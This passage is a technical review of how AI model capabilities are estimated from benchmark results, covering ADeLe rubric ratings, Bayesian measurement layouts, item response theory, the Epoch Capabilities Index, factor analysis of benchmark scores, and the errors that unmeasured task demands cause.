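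The forest's probabilities are also well calibrated, differing from the actual success rates by an average of about 2 percentage points for new tasks and 4 for new benchmarks. A language model that Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned to predict success from the text of the question did equally well on familiar tasks, but its score fell to 0.788 on new ones, with a calibration error of 7.5 points. Rubric ratings seem to generalize to new tasks better than what the fine-tuned model learned from the wording.

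The last row of the table is the baseline for judging the value of detailed profiles. It uses a single GPT-4o rating of how hard each question looked. Using 19 numbers instead improves prediction by 0.11 on familiar tasks but by only 0.05 on new benchmarks. Much of what helps to predict success on an unfamiliar benchmark is therefore general difficulty, which can't show which capability a model lacks.

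Zhou and colleagues also tried to predict success from the capability profile. They applied the logistic function to the difference between capability and demand on each scale, then combined the results with unguessability in a generalised mean. The best version had a calibration error of 10.6 points and an AUROC of 0.757, clearly worse than the forest's 0.838 on familiar tasks. ADeLe's accurate predictions come from the forest, but its explanations, which Cambridge Judge Business School's summary also calls accurate, rest on the profiles. The forest's good results are therefore little evidence that the levels in the profile are right.

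In ADeLe, GPT-4o assigns the ratings, a curve fit produces each capability level, and a random forest makes the predictions. No step is Bayesian, but Zhou and colleagues note that the ratings could be used in a Bayesian model like that of Burden and colleagues.

### Putting the ratings into a measurement layout

Prunty and colleagues did this in August 2026 with new rubrics for 18 capabilities relevant to ordinary work. The capabilities differ from ADeLe's 18 scales and fall into four families: memory, executive control, understanding of objects and space, and social and communicative skills. Each rubric again runs from 0 to 5. Two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, rated questions from 22 benchmarks.

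Prunty and colleagues dropped two capabilities, "attention and inhibitory control" and prospective memory (remembering to do something later), because the correlation between the two models' ratings was at most 0.09 for each. For the other 16 capabilities, the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.81, and they averaged the two ratings.

Many of these 16 demands are correlated, because hard questions tend to be high on all of them. Prunty and colleagues therefore merged them into eight groups, such as "information integration and control" and "action planning and simulation". The resulting estimates are more stable, but they can no longer distinguish capabilities within a group.

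The layout then compares each capability with the corresponding demand. Both are on a logarithmic scale, on which one more level multiplies the difficulty by about 2.7, and the margin is capability minus demand, as before. Demands of 0 drop out. A single formula pools the remaining margins:

z = α − (1/τ) × log(average of e^(−τ × margin)), and probability of success = σ(z).

Here α is the intercept, and τ, the *temperature*, controls how much the weakest capability matters. Near τ = 0 the result is close to the plain average of the margins, and as τ grows it approaches the smallest margin. The table shows the effect for a system that exceeds one demand by 3 and falls short of another by 1, with an intercept of 0.

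| Temperature τ | Pooled value z | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| 1 (the value Prunty and colleagues use) | −0.33 | 0.42 |
| 2 | −0.65 | 0.34 |
| Very large | −1.00 | 0.27 |

All six systems in the study share one estimated intercept, which sets the overall height of the profiles. A capability level marks the demand at which a system succeeds half the time only if this intercept is zero. With an intercept of 1, for instance, a system whose capabilities exactly matched a task's demands would succeed 73% of the time.

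This part of the method is Bayesian. Every capability has the same prior, a normal distribution with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.8, and the No-U-Turn Sampler produces a joint posterior for all eight. But the model treats the ratings as fixed, so the posterior standard deviations leave out possible rating errors and understate the real uncertainty.

### Why the recovery test was an easy one

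Prunty and colleagues reported correlations of up to 0.98 for their 20 simulated agents, but their test was much easier than the blind test by Burden and colleagues, so these results are not necessarily better than Team B's in the blind test.

In the blind test, some of Team A's rules used features that were missing from Team B's layout. Prunty and colleagues, by contrast, drew their agents' capabilities from the layout's prior and generated the results with its formula, ratings and temperature, so no agent could have a weakness that the layout could not express. Their test can show that 19,535 questions contain enough information to recover a profile if the formula is true, but not whether the formula is true of real systems.

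The same applies to the choice of temperature. For each temperature τ, the researchers simulated agents with that temperature and then fitted the layout using the same value. This shows which kind of agent has the easiest profile to recover, but companies may not build that kind. Simulating agents with one temperature and fitting them with another would be more informative, as would comparing how well different temperatures predict withheld results from real systems.

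### Profiles of six AI systems

The six systems are Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google, and GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-nano and o4-mini from OpenAI. The table gives averages over all six. The last column shows how strongly the estimate for one capability is tied to the estimate for another in the posterior. Values near 1 mean that the results can barely separate the two.

| Capability | Success rate on questions that need it | Estimated level | Standard deviation | Strongest correlation with another capability |
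|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic memory (general knowledge) | 59.0% | 5.59 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Social cognition | 65.2% | 4.08 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Language | 58.8% | 4.02 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Information integration and control | 58.8% | 3.70 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Episodic memory | 56.0% | 3.23 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| Action planning and simulation | 57.3% | 1.99 | 0.19 | 0.61 |
| Instrumental reasoning | 56.8% | 1.22 | 0.15 | 0.66 |
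| Object permanence | 45.8% | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.73 |

The success rates for semantic memory and instrumental reasoning are almost equal, but the estimated levels are more than four units apart. A category score could not distinguish the two abilities, because nearly every question requires both. The pattern of results can, because failures become more common as the rating for one ability rises but not as the rating for the other rises. If the formula is roughly right, this is a good example of what triangulation adds.

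The results separate the three lowest capabilities least well. Under the pooling rule, a system's weakest capabilities largely determine whether it succeeds. This gives them the smallest standard deviations, but lowering any one of the three in the layout can also explain many failures. It is safer to conclude that the systems are weak somewhere in planning and reasoning about actions and objects than that object permanence in particular is their greatest problem.

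The estimates also lie far from the prior mean, with semantic memory 3.2 prior standard deviations above it and object permanence 3.4 below. Among the 160 capability levels of the 20 simulated agents (eight for each), we would expect only about 0.2 values this extreme. The recovery test therefore provides little evidence about profiles as uneven as those of the real systems. Real profiles may be more uneven than Prunty and colleagues assumed, but a formula that fits real systems poorly could also produce such extreme estimates.

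The battery has too few hard questions to test the top of the scale. After averaging and merging, no question reaches level 5 on any capability and few reach level 4, so a semantic-memory level of 5.59 is an extrapolation.

Differences between systems are perhaps easier to trust than differences between capabilities, since all six systems answered the same battery. Gemini 3.1 Pro reaches a level of 4.25 in action planning and simulation, compared with 2.37 for the next best system, Gemini 3 Flash. These two also lead clearly in information integration and control, with levels of about 5, while the others range from roughly 2 to 4. Their lead in knowledge and language is much smaller. Prunty and colleagues conclude that the strongest systems differ from the rest mainly in planning and control, but they add that the battery consists mostly of text questions and includes little planning over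 many steps. They tested the models without the memory and tools that many products add.

### Language models as judges of their own tests

In both studies, language models rate the questions that the researchers then use to test language models. One objection is that this is circular. If a model misjudges what a question requires, perhaps because it lacks the ability itself, the error carries over from the ratings to the capability profile.

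Prunty and colleagues reply that rating the questions and being profiled are separate roles. The annotating model only sorts questions into the levels of rubrics that people wrote, and earlier work has found that language models agree well with human experts at such sorting. This answers part of the objection, since applying a rubric to a question is often easier than answering the question. But the roles are less separate than they suggest, because Gemini 3 Flash rated the questions and is also one of the six systems profiled, and GPT-4o did both jobs in ADeLe.

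Zhou and colleagues repeated the annotation with DeepSeek-V3, a model from another company, in place of GPT-4o. DeepSeek-V3's agreement with the human consensus was 0.83, and random forests that used its ratings predicted success almost as well as those that used GPT-4o's (0.835 on familiar tasks, 0.809 on new tasks and 0.739 on new benchmarks). GPT-4o was still the most predictable of the 15 models, so its predictability did not come from rating its own test.

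They also checked whether GPT-4o tends to fail the questions on which its ratings differ from those of people. The average correlation across the 18 scales was −0.06, and they conclude that there is little or no association. However, the correlations range from −0.35 for attention to 0.38 for applied science, and the positive and negative ones cancel out in the average. With 50 questions per scale, chance alone would produce a correlation beyond about ±0.28 on roughly one scale in 20, but 5 of the 18 are beyond it. On some scales, then, how GPT-4o rates a question may be linked to whether it can answer it.

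The ratings predict success on entirely new benchmarks, so they must contain real information despite the circularity. The circularity is a more serious problem for the names of the capabilities. GPT-4o's single difficulty rating already predicts success fairly well, so predictive success cannot show that the logic scale measures logic. Agreement with human raters supports the names, but the sample is small, and people judge what a question demands of a person rather than of a model. Prunty and colleagues have two full sets of ratings, so a simple check would be to estimate the Gemini profiles from GPT-4o's ratings alone and the OpenAI profiles from Gemini's, and see whether the profiles change.

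### Matching the profiles to jobs

Prunty and colleagues built the profiles to help organisations decide which work to give to AI systems. They asked employees what their work requires, because they had no rated examples of workplace tasks. After quality checks, they had answers from 410 people in six kinds of job, from warehouse work to programming. Respondents each chose the five most important activities in their role from a list of 18 that included checking, researching and building rapport. For each chosen activity, respondents then designed a "robot helper" by picking the five capabilities it would need most and dividing 100 points among them.

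The average points, scaled to add up to 1, serve as weights. A system's suitability for an activity is the weighted geometric mean of its capabilities, so on the logarithmic scale it is just a weighted average:

log suitability = Σ weight × capability level.

Prunty and colleagues repeat this calculation for each draw from the posterior, so the suitability score reflects the uncertainty in the profile. They also allow for uncertainty in the weights.

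Gemini 3.1 Pro came first for all 18 activities and Gemini 3 Flash second, with the other four systems in a lower, overlapping group. The ranking hardly changes because employees weighted the capabilities similarly for nearly every activity, with most of the weight on planning, memory and language. The same two systems also have the highest plain averages of their eight capability levels, at 3.70 and 3.38, while the rest average between about 2.6 and 2.9. The detailed profiles therefore added little to the choice of system here. The main exceptions were social activities. For example, GPT-4o-mini led the lower group for building rapport.

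The score can rank systems and activities, but an employer can't use it to determine whether a system is good enough, because the weights measure how important each capability is to an activity, not what level the activity requires. Suppose an activity has a weight of 0.6 on language and 0.4 on planning. A system at level 4 in language and level 2 in planning scores 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.2. A system at levels 3 and 3.5 also scores 3.2. If the activity requires planning at level 3, only the second system meets that requirement.

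Importance ratings are also likely to miss capabilities that people take for granted. Employees rarely chose object permanence, presumably because no colleague has ever lacked it, yet it is the lowest capability in the six systems' average profile. A system could therefore receive a high suitability score for an activity that depends on object permanence and still perform it badly.

In a case study of one company with 35 respondents, Prunty and colleagues split activities at the median into high and low suitability. This method always rates about half of the activities as highly suitable, even if no system can do any of them. The researchers present the scores as a way to choose candidates for a pilot, not as a replacement for one. To set a real threshold, they propose rating samples of actual work with the same rubrics as the benchmark questions. This would put the work and the systems on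 one scale, so the layout could predict a probability of success.

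## Estimating capabilities from the scores of many models at once

A measurement layout for language models requires rating each question on each demand. Researchers who have results from many models don't need these ratings. A question that most models get wrong is probably hard, and a model that gets hard questions right is probably capable, so a table of scores contains information about both difficulty and capability. *Item response theory* is a family of statistical models that estimate them together. It comes from educational testing, where it lets examiners compare students who took different exams.

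### Inferring difficulty and capability together

A common version adds a slope to the Rasch model:

probability of success = σ(a(θ − b)).

Here θ is the model's capability, b is the question's difficulty and a is its slope, which works like the slope k in a layout. A question with a steep slope separates models whose capability is just below its difficulty from those just above it.

The single number b combines everything that makes the question hard, whereas the demands in a layout are separate. Researchers who have only average scores often treat a whole benchmark as one question and the share of correct answers as the probability of success.

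Suppose three benchmarks all have a slope of 1. Model A was tested on the easy and medium ones and scored 73% and 27%. Model B was tested on the medium and hard ones and scored 73% and 50%. Inverting the logistic function turns A's scores into margins of 1 and −1, so the medium benchmark is 2 units harder than the easy one. B's margin on the medium benchmark is 1, so B is 2 units more capable than A. B's margin on the hard benchmark is 0, so its difficulty equals B's capability. If we set the easy benchmark's difficulty to 0, then A's capability is 1, the medium benchmark's difficulty is 2, and B's capability and the hard benchmark's difficulty are both 3.

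| Model | Capability | Easy (difficulty 0) | Medium (difficulty 2) | Hard (difficulty 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 73% | 27% | 12% (predicted) |
| B | 3 | 95% (predicted) | 73% | 50% |

The calculation works only because both models have scores on the medium benchmark. If they had no benchmark in common, and no third model connected them, their scores could not show which was more capable.

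A Bayesian version gives every capability, difficulty and slope a prior, and its likelihood includes only the scores that exist, so nobody has to fill in missing scores before fitting. Each draw from the posterior then gives a prediction of a missing score, and the spread of these predictions shows how uncertain that score is. Leaving out missing scores is sound if the reason they are missing has nothing to do with what they would have been. This condition fails when a developer publishes only its good results.

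Each model's scores also improve the estimates for other models, because they help show how difficult the benchmarks are. Every additional model that takes both the easy and the medium benchmark makes the difference in difficulty between them more certain, and therefore also B's lead over a model that took only the easy one. Benchmarks can share information through a *hierarchical prior*, which treats the spread of slopes as unknown and estimates it from all the benchmarks. This prior keeps a new benchmark's slope close to the typical one when there are only a few scores, but the slope can move further away as more scores are added.

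### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known scale of this kind for language models is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI publishes and updates. It is based on *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* by Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), which Google DeepMind funded and two of its researchers co-wrote. The paper places 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale using 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the 6,802 needed to cover every model on every benchmark.

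Some of the scores came from Epoch AI's own evaluations, which use a consistent set-up. Others came from outside sources that may prompt the models differently or give them different software. Ho and colleagues left out any model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, because such models do little to connect one benchmark with another.

Ho and colleagues used the formula above, with one capability per model and one difficulty and slope per benchmark. They fitted it by least squares, choosing the values that minimise the sum of squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty on large values. The scores alone don't determine the scale's zero point or unit, because the predictions stay the same if you add 10 to every capability and difficulty, or if you double them all and halve every slope. They fixed both by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common sense,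 a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the Bayesian model that has since replaced least squares. Capabilities and difficulties have flat priors, and the slopes have a hierarchical one. The model also estimates how noisy each benchmark is, and assumes that scores scatter less near 0% and 100% than in the middle. For example, if scores on a benchmark typically miss the prediction by 10 points around 50%, they miss it by about 4 points around 95%. The No-U-Turn Sampler draws samples from the posterior, as it does for layouts.

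After fitting, Epoch AI rescales the scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150 in every draw. These two models' scores therefore have no uncertainty, and the 90% interval for any other model describes its position relative to them.

An index of 150 means a model should score 50% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 150. On benchmarks of other difficulties, its expected score also depends on the benchmark's slope. Two of Epoch AI's benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same estimated difficulty of 145.4 but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model at 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. To go from 20% to 80%, a model's index has to rise by about 35 points on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

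A model's score on the index has no meaning by itself, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, so Ho and colleagues compared it with time horizons, which measure how long people need for the tasks that a model can complete at a given success rate. On their original scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65, a gap that corresponds to a time horizon about 48 times as long under their fitted formula. The index predicted the logarithm of the time horizon with an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

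This is useful evidence that the index tracks something outside its own benchmarks, but it is weaker than it looks. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises correlations between measures that cover a long period. A good match across several generations therefore does not show that the index can predict which of two current models will handle longer tasks.

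Ho and colleagues say that one number cannot fully describe a model's capabilities, and their formula's prediction errors show where it fails. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than the formula predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which requires models to interpret images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. They treat this as weak evidence that Anthropic and Google focused on different things.

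Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, which are the closest the ECI comes to a capability profile. A model that scores 160 for mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model with a general index of 160. But Epoch AI rescales each index to rise at the same pace as the general one, so the indices can't show whether models have improved faster at mathematics than at programming.

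The choice of benchmarks also affects how much weight each question gets. Ho and colleagues note that if someone split one benchmark into two similar halves, its questions would count twice, even though no model had answered any new ones. They would prefer to use results on individual questions, but for many benchmarks only the averages are available.

### Factor analysis and the choice of rotation

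To find out whether the scores contain more than one capability, researchers often use *factor analysis*. It explains correlations between tests by a smaller number of hidden quantities, called *factors*. For a benchmark j and two factors, the model is

score on j = λ(j,1) × factor 1 + λ(j,2) × factor 2 + remainder,

where the scores are standardised to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The weights λ, called *loadings*, show how strongly each factor affects the benchmark. The remainder is whatever is specific to that benchmark, including noise.

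The analysis finds loadings that reproduce the observed correlations, without the evaluator specifying what the factors are. With two or more factors, infinitely many solutions are equally good. Here are two of them for a coding benchmark and a mathematics benchmark. Real analyses need more than two benchmarks, but the arithmetic is the same.

| Benchmark | Solution 1: general ability | Solution 1: leaning towards coding | Solution 2: coding ability | Solution 2: mathematical ability |
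|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.28 |
| Mathematics | 0.80 | −0.40 | 0.28 | 0.85 |

A model that is 1 unit above average on both factors of the first solution has predicted scores of 0.80 + 0.40 = 1.20 for coding and 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40 for mathematics. In the second solution, the same model has 1.41 units of coding ability and an average mathematical ability of 0, so its predicted scores are again 0.85 × 1.41 = 1.20 for coding and 0.28 × 1.41 = 0.40 for mathematics. Both solutions also imply a correlation of 0.48 between the benchmarks. The two solutions give the same predictions for every model, so more scores on these benchmarks could not favour one solution over the other.

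If we plot the benchmarks as points with their loadings as coordinates, the second solution is the first with the axes turned by 45 degrees, so this freedom is called *rotation*. It is an identifiability problem, like the intercept in Prunty and colleagues' layout. The usual remedy is to choose the rotation in which each benchmark depends mainly on one factor, because such factors are easier to name. This convention is reasonable, but it isn't evidence that the models work this way.

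Choosing one set of names over another requires evidence from outside the scores. For instance, if training a model on more code raised its coding results and left its mathematics results unchanged, that would favour the second solution. Ratings of what the questions demand could also help. A layout avoids rotation by fixing in advance which capability each demand calls on, so its evaluator has already made this choice, rightly or wrongly.

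### How many capabilities the scores contain

Models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs. Benchmarks in the same category correlated at 0.79 and those in different categories at 0.68, so the category makes little difference.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for what a single scale misses. It uses *principal component analysis*, a relative of factor analysis that finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most across models, then the one that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. The analysis covered benchmarks from 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores each. The first component accounted for about half of the variation, and the benchmarks that contributed most to it had positive weights.

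Some components will appear even in random numbers, so a *parallel analysis* compares the real components with those from random tables of the same size. The first real component was clearly larger, but the second was only borderline, so the result supports two capabilities less strongly than some later references to it suggest.

The second component gave positive weights to tests in which a model works through a task on a computer, and negative weights to benchmarks for vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI called it "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude. This component is uncorrelated with the first by construction, so it resembles the "leaning" in the first solution above. A different rotation of the same two components might have suggested an agentic capability and a mathematical one.

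Filling in missing scores may also have affected the result. This kind of analysis needs a complete table, so each missing score was estimated from the five most similar models. An unusual combination of strengths is hard to recover this way if those models lack it.

Zhou and colleagues object that the findings of this whole line of work depend on which models and benchmarks the researcher includes. Earlier results support this objection, and Zhu (2026) lists several in *One Capability or Many*. Burnell, Hernández-Orallo and two colleagues found three factors in the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks, whereas Maimon and colleagues found eight in the scores of 60 models on 44 benchmarks. The studies also used different rules for deciding when to stop adding factors.

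The choice of models affects how strongly their scores correlate. Suppose a model's coding and mathematics scores are each the sum of overall progress, which both share, and a separate part with a variance of 1. Among models from several years, overall progress might have a variance of 4, which gives a correlation of 4 / (4 + 1), or 0.80. Among models from a single season, that variance might be only 0.5, and the correlation falls to 0.5 / (0.5 + 1), or 0.33. The scores appear to reflect one dominant capability in the first group and two fairly separate ones in the second, although they arise in the same way in both.

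A defender of the general factor could reply that it keeps appearing as a large first factor, even though the number of smaller factors varies from study to study. Ilić and Gignac found it across 591 models and twelve tests, and it is just as strong in newer data.

#### A structural test and a predictive test

Zhu examined whether benchmarks based on paid work measure anything that academic ones do not. On 6 July 2026, the leaderboard Zhu used, run by the company Artificial Analysis, listed 548 model configurations, with some models appearing several times under different reasoning settings. Only 96 configurations had scores on all twelve benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks are "economic", such as GDPval, in which judges compare the quality of professional work.

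The structural test is whether the four economic benchmarks form a factor of their own. In Zhu's data, the first component accounted for 9.53 of the 12 units of variation (one per benchmark), far above the 1.79 that random data would rarely exceed. The second accounted for 0.91, below its random threshold of 1.57. The rule Zhu had fixed beforehand therefore allowed only one factor, so by this test the economic benchmarks do not measure a separate capability. Adjusting every score for the model's release date did not change the result.

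Zhu also extracted three factors, against the rule, to see what they would look like. After the adjustment for release date, all four economic benchmarks loaded mainly on the same factor, which Zhu describes as agentic and close to real work. But AA-Omniscience, a test of broad knowledge that penalises invented answers, had a loading of 0.69 on that factor, higher than the loadings of two of the economic benchmarks. Zhu's description does not fit AA-Omniscience very well, and it is hard to choose a better one without an argument from outside the factor analysis.

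To test prediction, Zhu withheld one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven, summarised either as a plain average or as three factors. The predictions were for configurations not used in the fit. With a regularised linear method, the average explained 77% of the variation in the economic scores and the three factors explained 81%. Using the factors instead of the average reduced the mean squared error by 0.037 in standardised units (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), or about a sixth. The improvement was clear for three of the four economic benchmarks, but the interval for the fourth included zero.

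The two tests can give different results without contradicting each other, because they require different amounts of evidence. One detects a second factor only if it is large enough to stand out from random data in a sample of 96. The other measures prediction, and a small but consistent improvement can be convincing at that sample size even when the factor behind it is too small for the first test to detect.

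The predictive result does not show that the economic benchmarks share a capability of their own, because the three factors improved predictions for the other eight benchmarks by slightly more (0.048 on average). Part of the gain may come from better weighting, since a plain average counts every benchmark equally and three factors can give more weight to the relevant ones. The gain also depends on the method. The average did better than the three factors when the predictors were built from decision trees, although these fitted the economic scores less well. Zhu did not run the harder test of withholding all four economic benchmarks at once.

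After adjustment for release date, the first of the three factors accounted for 59.6% of the variation that the benchmarks share, down from 74.5%, though the interval for this drop includes zero. The adjustment also removes real progress, because newer models are better partly through better training.

#### Six structures compared

In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analyzed answers to individual questions instead of averages, using more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking based on six benchmarks. They proposed six possible factor structures and tested how well each one explained the answers, rather than letting an analysis find the factors. The benchmarks contain too many questions to fit at once, so they repeated the analysis on many random samples of questions.

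The table gives three results for each structure. RMSEA measures the mismatch between the correlations that the structure implies and those in the data. AUC (the same measure as Zhou and colleagues' AUROC) and the average absolute error (the last column) measure how well the structure predicts answers that Hardy and colleagues withheld.

| Structure | RMSEA (lower is better) | AUC (higher is better) | Error (lower is better) |
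|---|---|---|---|
| Six unrelated factors, one per benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 | 0.22 |
| One general factor | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| A general factor that acts through six benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Six correlated factors | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| A general factor plus six unrelated ones ("bifactor") | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.21 |
| A general factor plus six correlated ones | 0.04 | 0.77 | 0.32 |

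The most flexible structure, in the last row, matches the correlations best but predicts withheld answers much worse than most of the others. This is a typical sign of overfitting, where a statistical model fits accidents in its data. The six unrelated factors in the first row match the correlations worst, because the benchmarks are related, but predict withheld answers as well as any other structure. Presumably an AI model's other answers on a benchmark are a good guide to its next answer there, so predicting withheld answers is a weak test of whether abilities are connected across benchmarks. The bifactor structure does well on both measures, and Hardy and colleagues built the rest of their analysis on it.

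A general factor plus one factor per benchmark is not a very satisfying answer to how many capabilities there are. A factor that belongs to a single benchmark could be a skill, or it could reflect the questions' format or some other demand they share. Hardy and colleagues also found that, under every structure, the answers to some pairs of questions were related in ways the factors could not explain, which violates local independence.

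Many entries on this leaderboard are modified copies of a few base models, so 4,000 models contain much less information than 4,000 independent ones. Who submitted a model and how they documented it together accounted for about 9% of the variation in scores, more than the model's architecture did. Hardy and colleagues warn against attributing this to particular people, because the category combines many differences in training and origin.

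### Separating capability from size and error

A general factor may also reflect something other than a capability, such as model size. In the Oxford master's thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) argues that ordinary factor analysis of language models mostly recovers their size. *Construct validity* is how well a test measures what it claims to measure. Kearns used Open LLM Leaderboard results for the individual tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems. According to Zhu's summary, a plain factor analysis produced one factor that accounted for 72% of the shared variation and tracked the number of parameters. Adjusting for size lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48.

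The usual alternative, a scaling law, predicts a model's scores from its size or from a summary of other scores. Kearns objects that scaling laws leave out measurement error. If some questions have wrong answer keys, or a model saw a benchmark during training, a scaling law treats the resulting scores as capability.

Kearns's *structured capabilities model* combines the two ideas by assuming that an AI model's size partly determines its capabilities, which then determine its scores, apart from an error on each task. AI models can therefore differ in capability despite being the same size, or in score despite having the same capabilities. Kearns reports that the structured capabilities model fits better than plain factor analysis on measures that penalise complexity, and predicts scores on unfamiliar tasks more accurately than scaling laws do.

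Keeping size in the statistical model seems better than subtracting its effect. Larger models are more capable in many ways, so removing everything related to size also removes some of the capability the analysis is supposed to measure. The error term can absorb a faulty answer key that affects one task. But if a developer trained a model on material that resembles all the tasks, every score would rise together, and the analysis would count the rise as capability. The method also needs parameter counts, which developers of the strongest models mostly keep secret, so Zhu used release dates instead.

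A factor that remains after all these adjustments still has two possible explanations, which Epoch AI calls "deep" and "contingent". In the deep case, one underlying ability helps with many unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the contingent case, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers work on all of them at once. Both cases would produce much the same scores, but only in the deep case would a high general factor be a good reason to expect success on a task that no developer had prepared for. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent case, because Anthropic's work on agentic coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

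### One system or a whole population

When an agent fails to find a hidden reward, a layout compares the failure with that agent's results on other tasks. A population model instead compares it with other agents' results on the same task.

The main complaint about population estimates is that they change when the population changes. In the example with models A and B, suppose a model C takes the easy and medium benchmarks and has margins of 2 and 1. The medium benchmark is 2 units harder than the easy one for A, but only 1 unit harder for C. A least-squares fit to the margins puts the difference at 1.5. B's estimated capability then falls from 3 to 2.5, although its scores have not changed. Epoch AI acknowledges that a model's index may shift slightly in this way.

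The shifts may be small once there is enough data. Ho and colleagues got very similar results when they changed their rule for including models. Researchers can also fix each benchmark's difficulty and slope after estimating them, then estimate only the capability of each new model, so that adding models doesn't change earlier estimates. Epoch AI does this for its domain-specific indices.

Freezing the task difficulties keeps the numbers stable, but their meaning still depends on the original population of models. If those models did better at coding than at interpreting images, the frozen difficulties will rate coding tasks as easier. A new kind of model with the opposite strengths would then get a number that is a poor measure of its capabilities.

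Layouts largely avoid this problem, except where several systems share an intercept, as in Prunty and colleagues' study. Layouts can also detect limits that all systems share. Suppose every model can keep track of five objects and none can keep track of eight. All of them would get the same score on a test with three-object and eight-object questions. Scores that don't vary can't correlate with anything, so factor analysis would find no memory factor. A layout for any one of these models would still find a limit between three and eight objects.

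However, a layout depends on its author's choices, and a missing feature can lead to a confident but wrong diagnosis, as happened with Agent 23. Defenders of layouts can answer that these choices are at least visible, so another evaluator can replace a formula and see whether predictions improve. Population methods also involve choices, such as which benchmarks to include, when to stop adding factors and how to rotate them, but a reader who sees only a ranking will not notice them.

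This reply is fair but incomplete, because having results from many models gives some protection against bad test questions. If every strong model gets a question wrong and many weak ones get it right, the answer key is probably faulty. An evaluator with only one system's results couldn't see this pattern, and the layout would count the failure against some capability.

Layouts also need far more data about each system. Epoch AI requires only four benchmark scores to include a system in its index, whereas Prunty and colleagues used about 19,500 rated questions. Language models can now do most of the rating, but they can't supply a system's results on individual questions or make up for a benchmark in which two demands always rise together.

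The two approaches can be combined. The linear logistic test model, which breaks a question's difficulty into separate parts, offers a starting point. Researchers could rate the demands of each question, as in ADeLe, and use the results of many models to estimate how much each demand adds to the difficulty, which cannot be determined from one system's results. The ratings would supply names for the capabilities and rule out arbitrary rotations. Questions that are much harder than their ratings predict would be worth inspecting by hand, since the ratings or the answer key may be wrong.

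## What goes wrong when tasks make demands nobody measured

An evaluator who infers capabilities from results can choose only among the explanations in the statistical model. If a task has an *unmeasured demand*, a requirement that the model leaves out, failures caused by that demand lower the estimate of some other capability. In the blind test, for example, Agent 23's trouble with certain types of task looked like trouble with platforms. Omissions can also raise an estimate, as they did for the two agents that merely went to where they had last seen the reward.

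### A fourth capability in the three-task example

In the three-task example, a system failed the hidden-reward task but passed a navigation task and a task that needed navigation and memory. The probability that it lacked object permanence was 0.82. Now suppose the hidden-reward task, unlike the other two, also involved climbing a ramp, and the evaluator never recorded this. Ramp climbing is then a fourth capability. Like the other three, it is present with probability 1/2, independently of the rest.

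A system with navigation, memory and object permanence fails the hidden-reward task with probability 0.1 if it can climb ramps and 0.9 if it can't, which averages 0.5. The original calculation used 0.1. The likelihood of all three results for this system therefore rises from 0.081 to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.405. The other seven likelihoods stay the same, because those systems lack something else that the hidden-reward task needs.

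The eight likelihoods now add up to 1.332, and the four for systems without object permanence add up to 0.828. The probability that the system lacks object permanence is therefore 0.828 / 1.332, or 0.62. The probability that it can't climb ramps is also 0.62, since the results fit both explanations equally well.

Repeating the three tasks makes the mistake worse. The table shows the probability that object permanence is absent if the same three results keep occurring.

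| Times the three results have occurred | Ramp climbing left out | Ramp climbing included |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.976 | 0.661 |
| 3 | 0.997 | 0.666 |
| Indefinitely | 1 | 2/3 |

If the model includes ramp climbing, three equally probable explanations remain no matter how long testing continues. The system may lack object permanence, ramp climbing or both. An evaluator who leaves out ramp climbing is almost certain after three rounds that the system lacks object permanence, even though a third of the systems that produce these results have it. More data makes an evaluator with the wrong model more confident, because the posterior measures uncertainty only among the explanations in the model.

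### How large the error can be

When capabilities have levels, the logistic formula gives the size of the error. Suppose a system's capability is one unit above a task's measured demand, so it would succeed with probability σ(1), or 0.73, if that were the only demand. If the task also has an unmeasured demand that the system meets 70% of the time, independently of the first, the system succeeds 0.7 × 0.73 = 51% of the time. An evaluator who knows only about the measured demand would infer from this success rate that the system's capability is 0.05 units above it, which is about 0.95 units too low.

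For a true margin m and a probability q of meeting the unmeasured demand, the general formula (with natural logarithms) is

error = log q − log(1 + (1 − q) × e^m).

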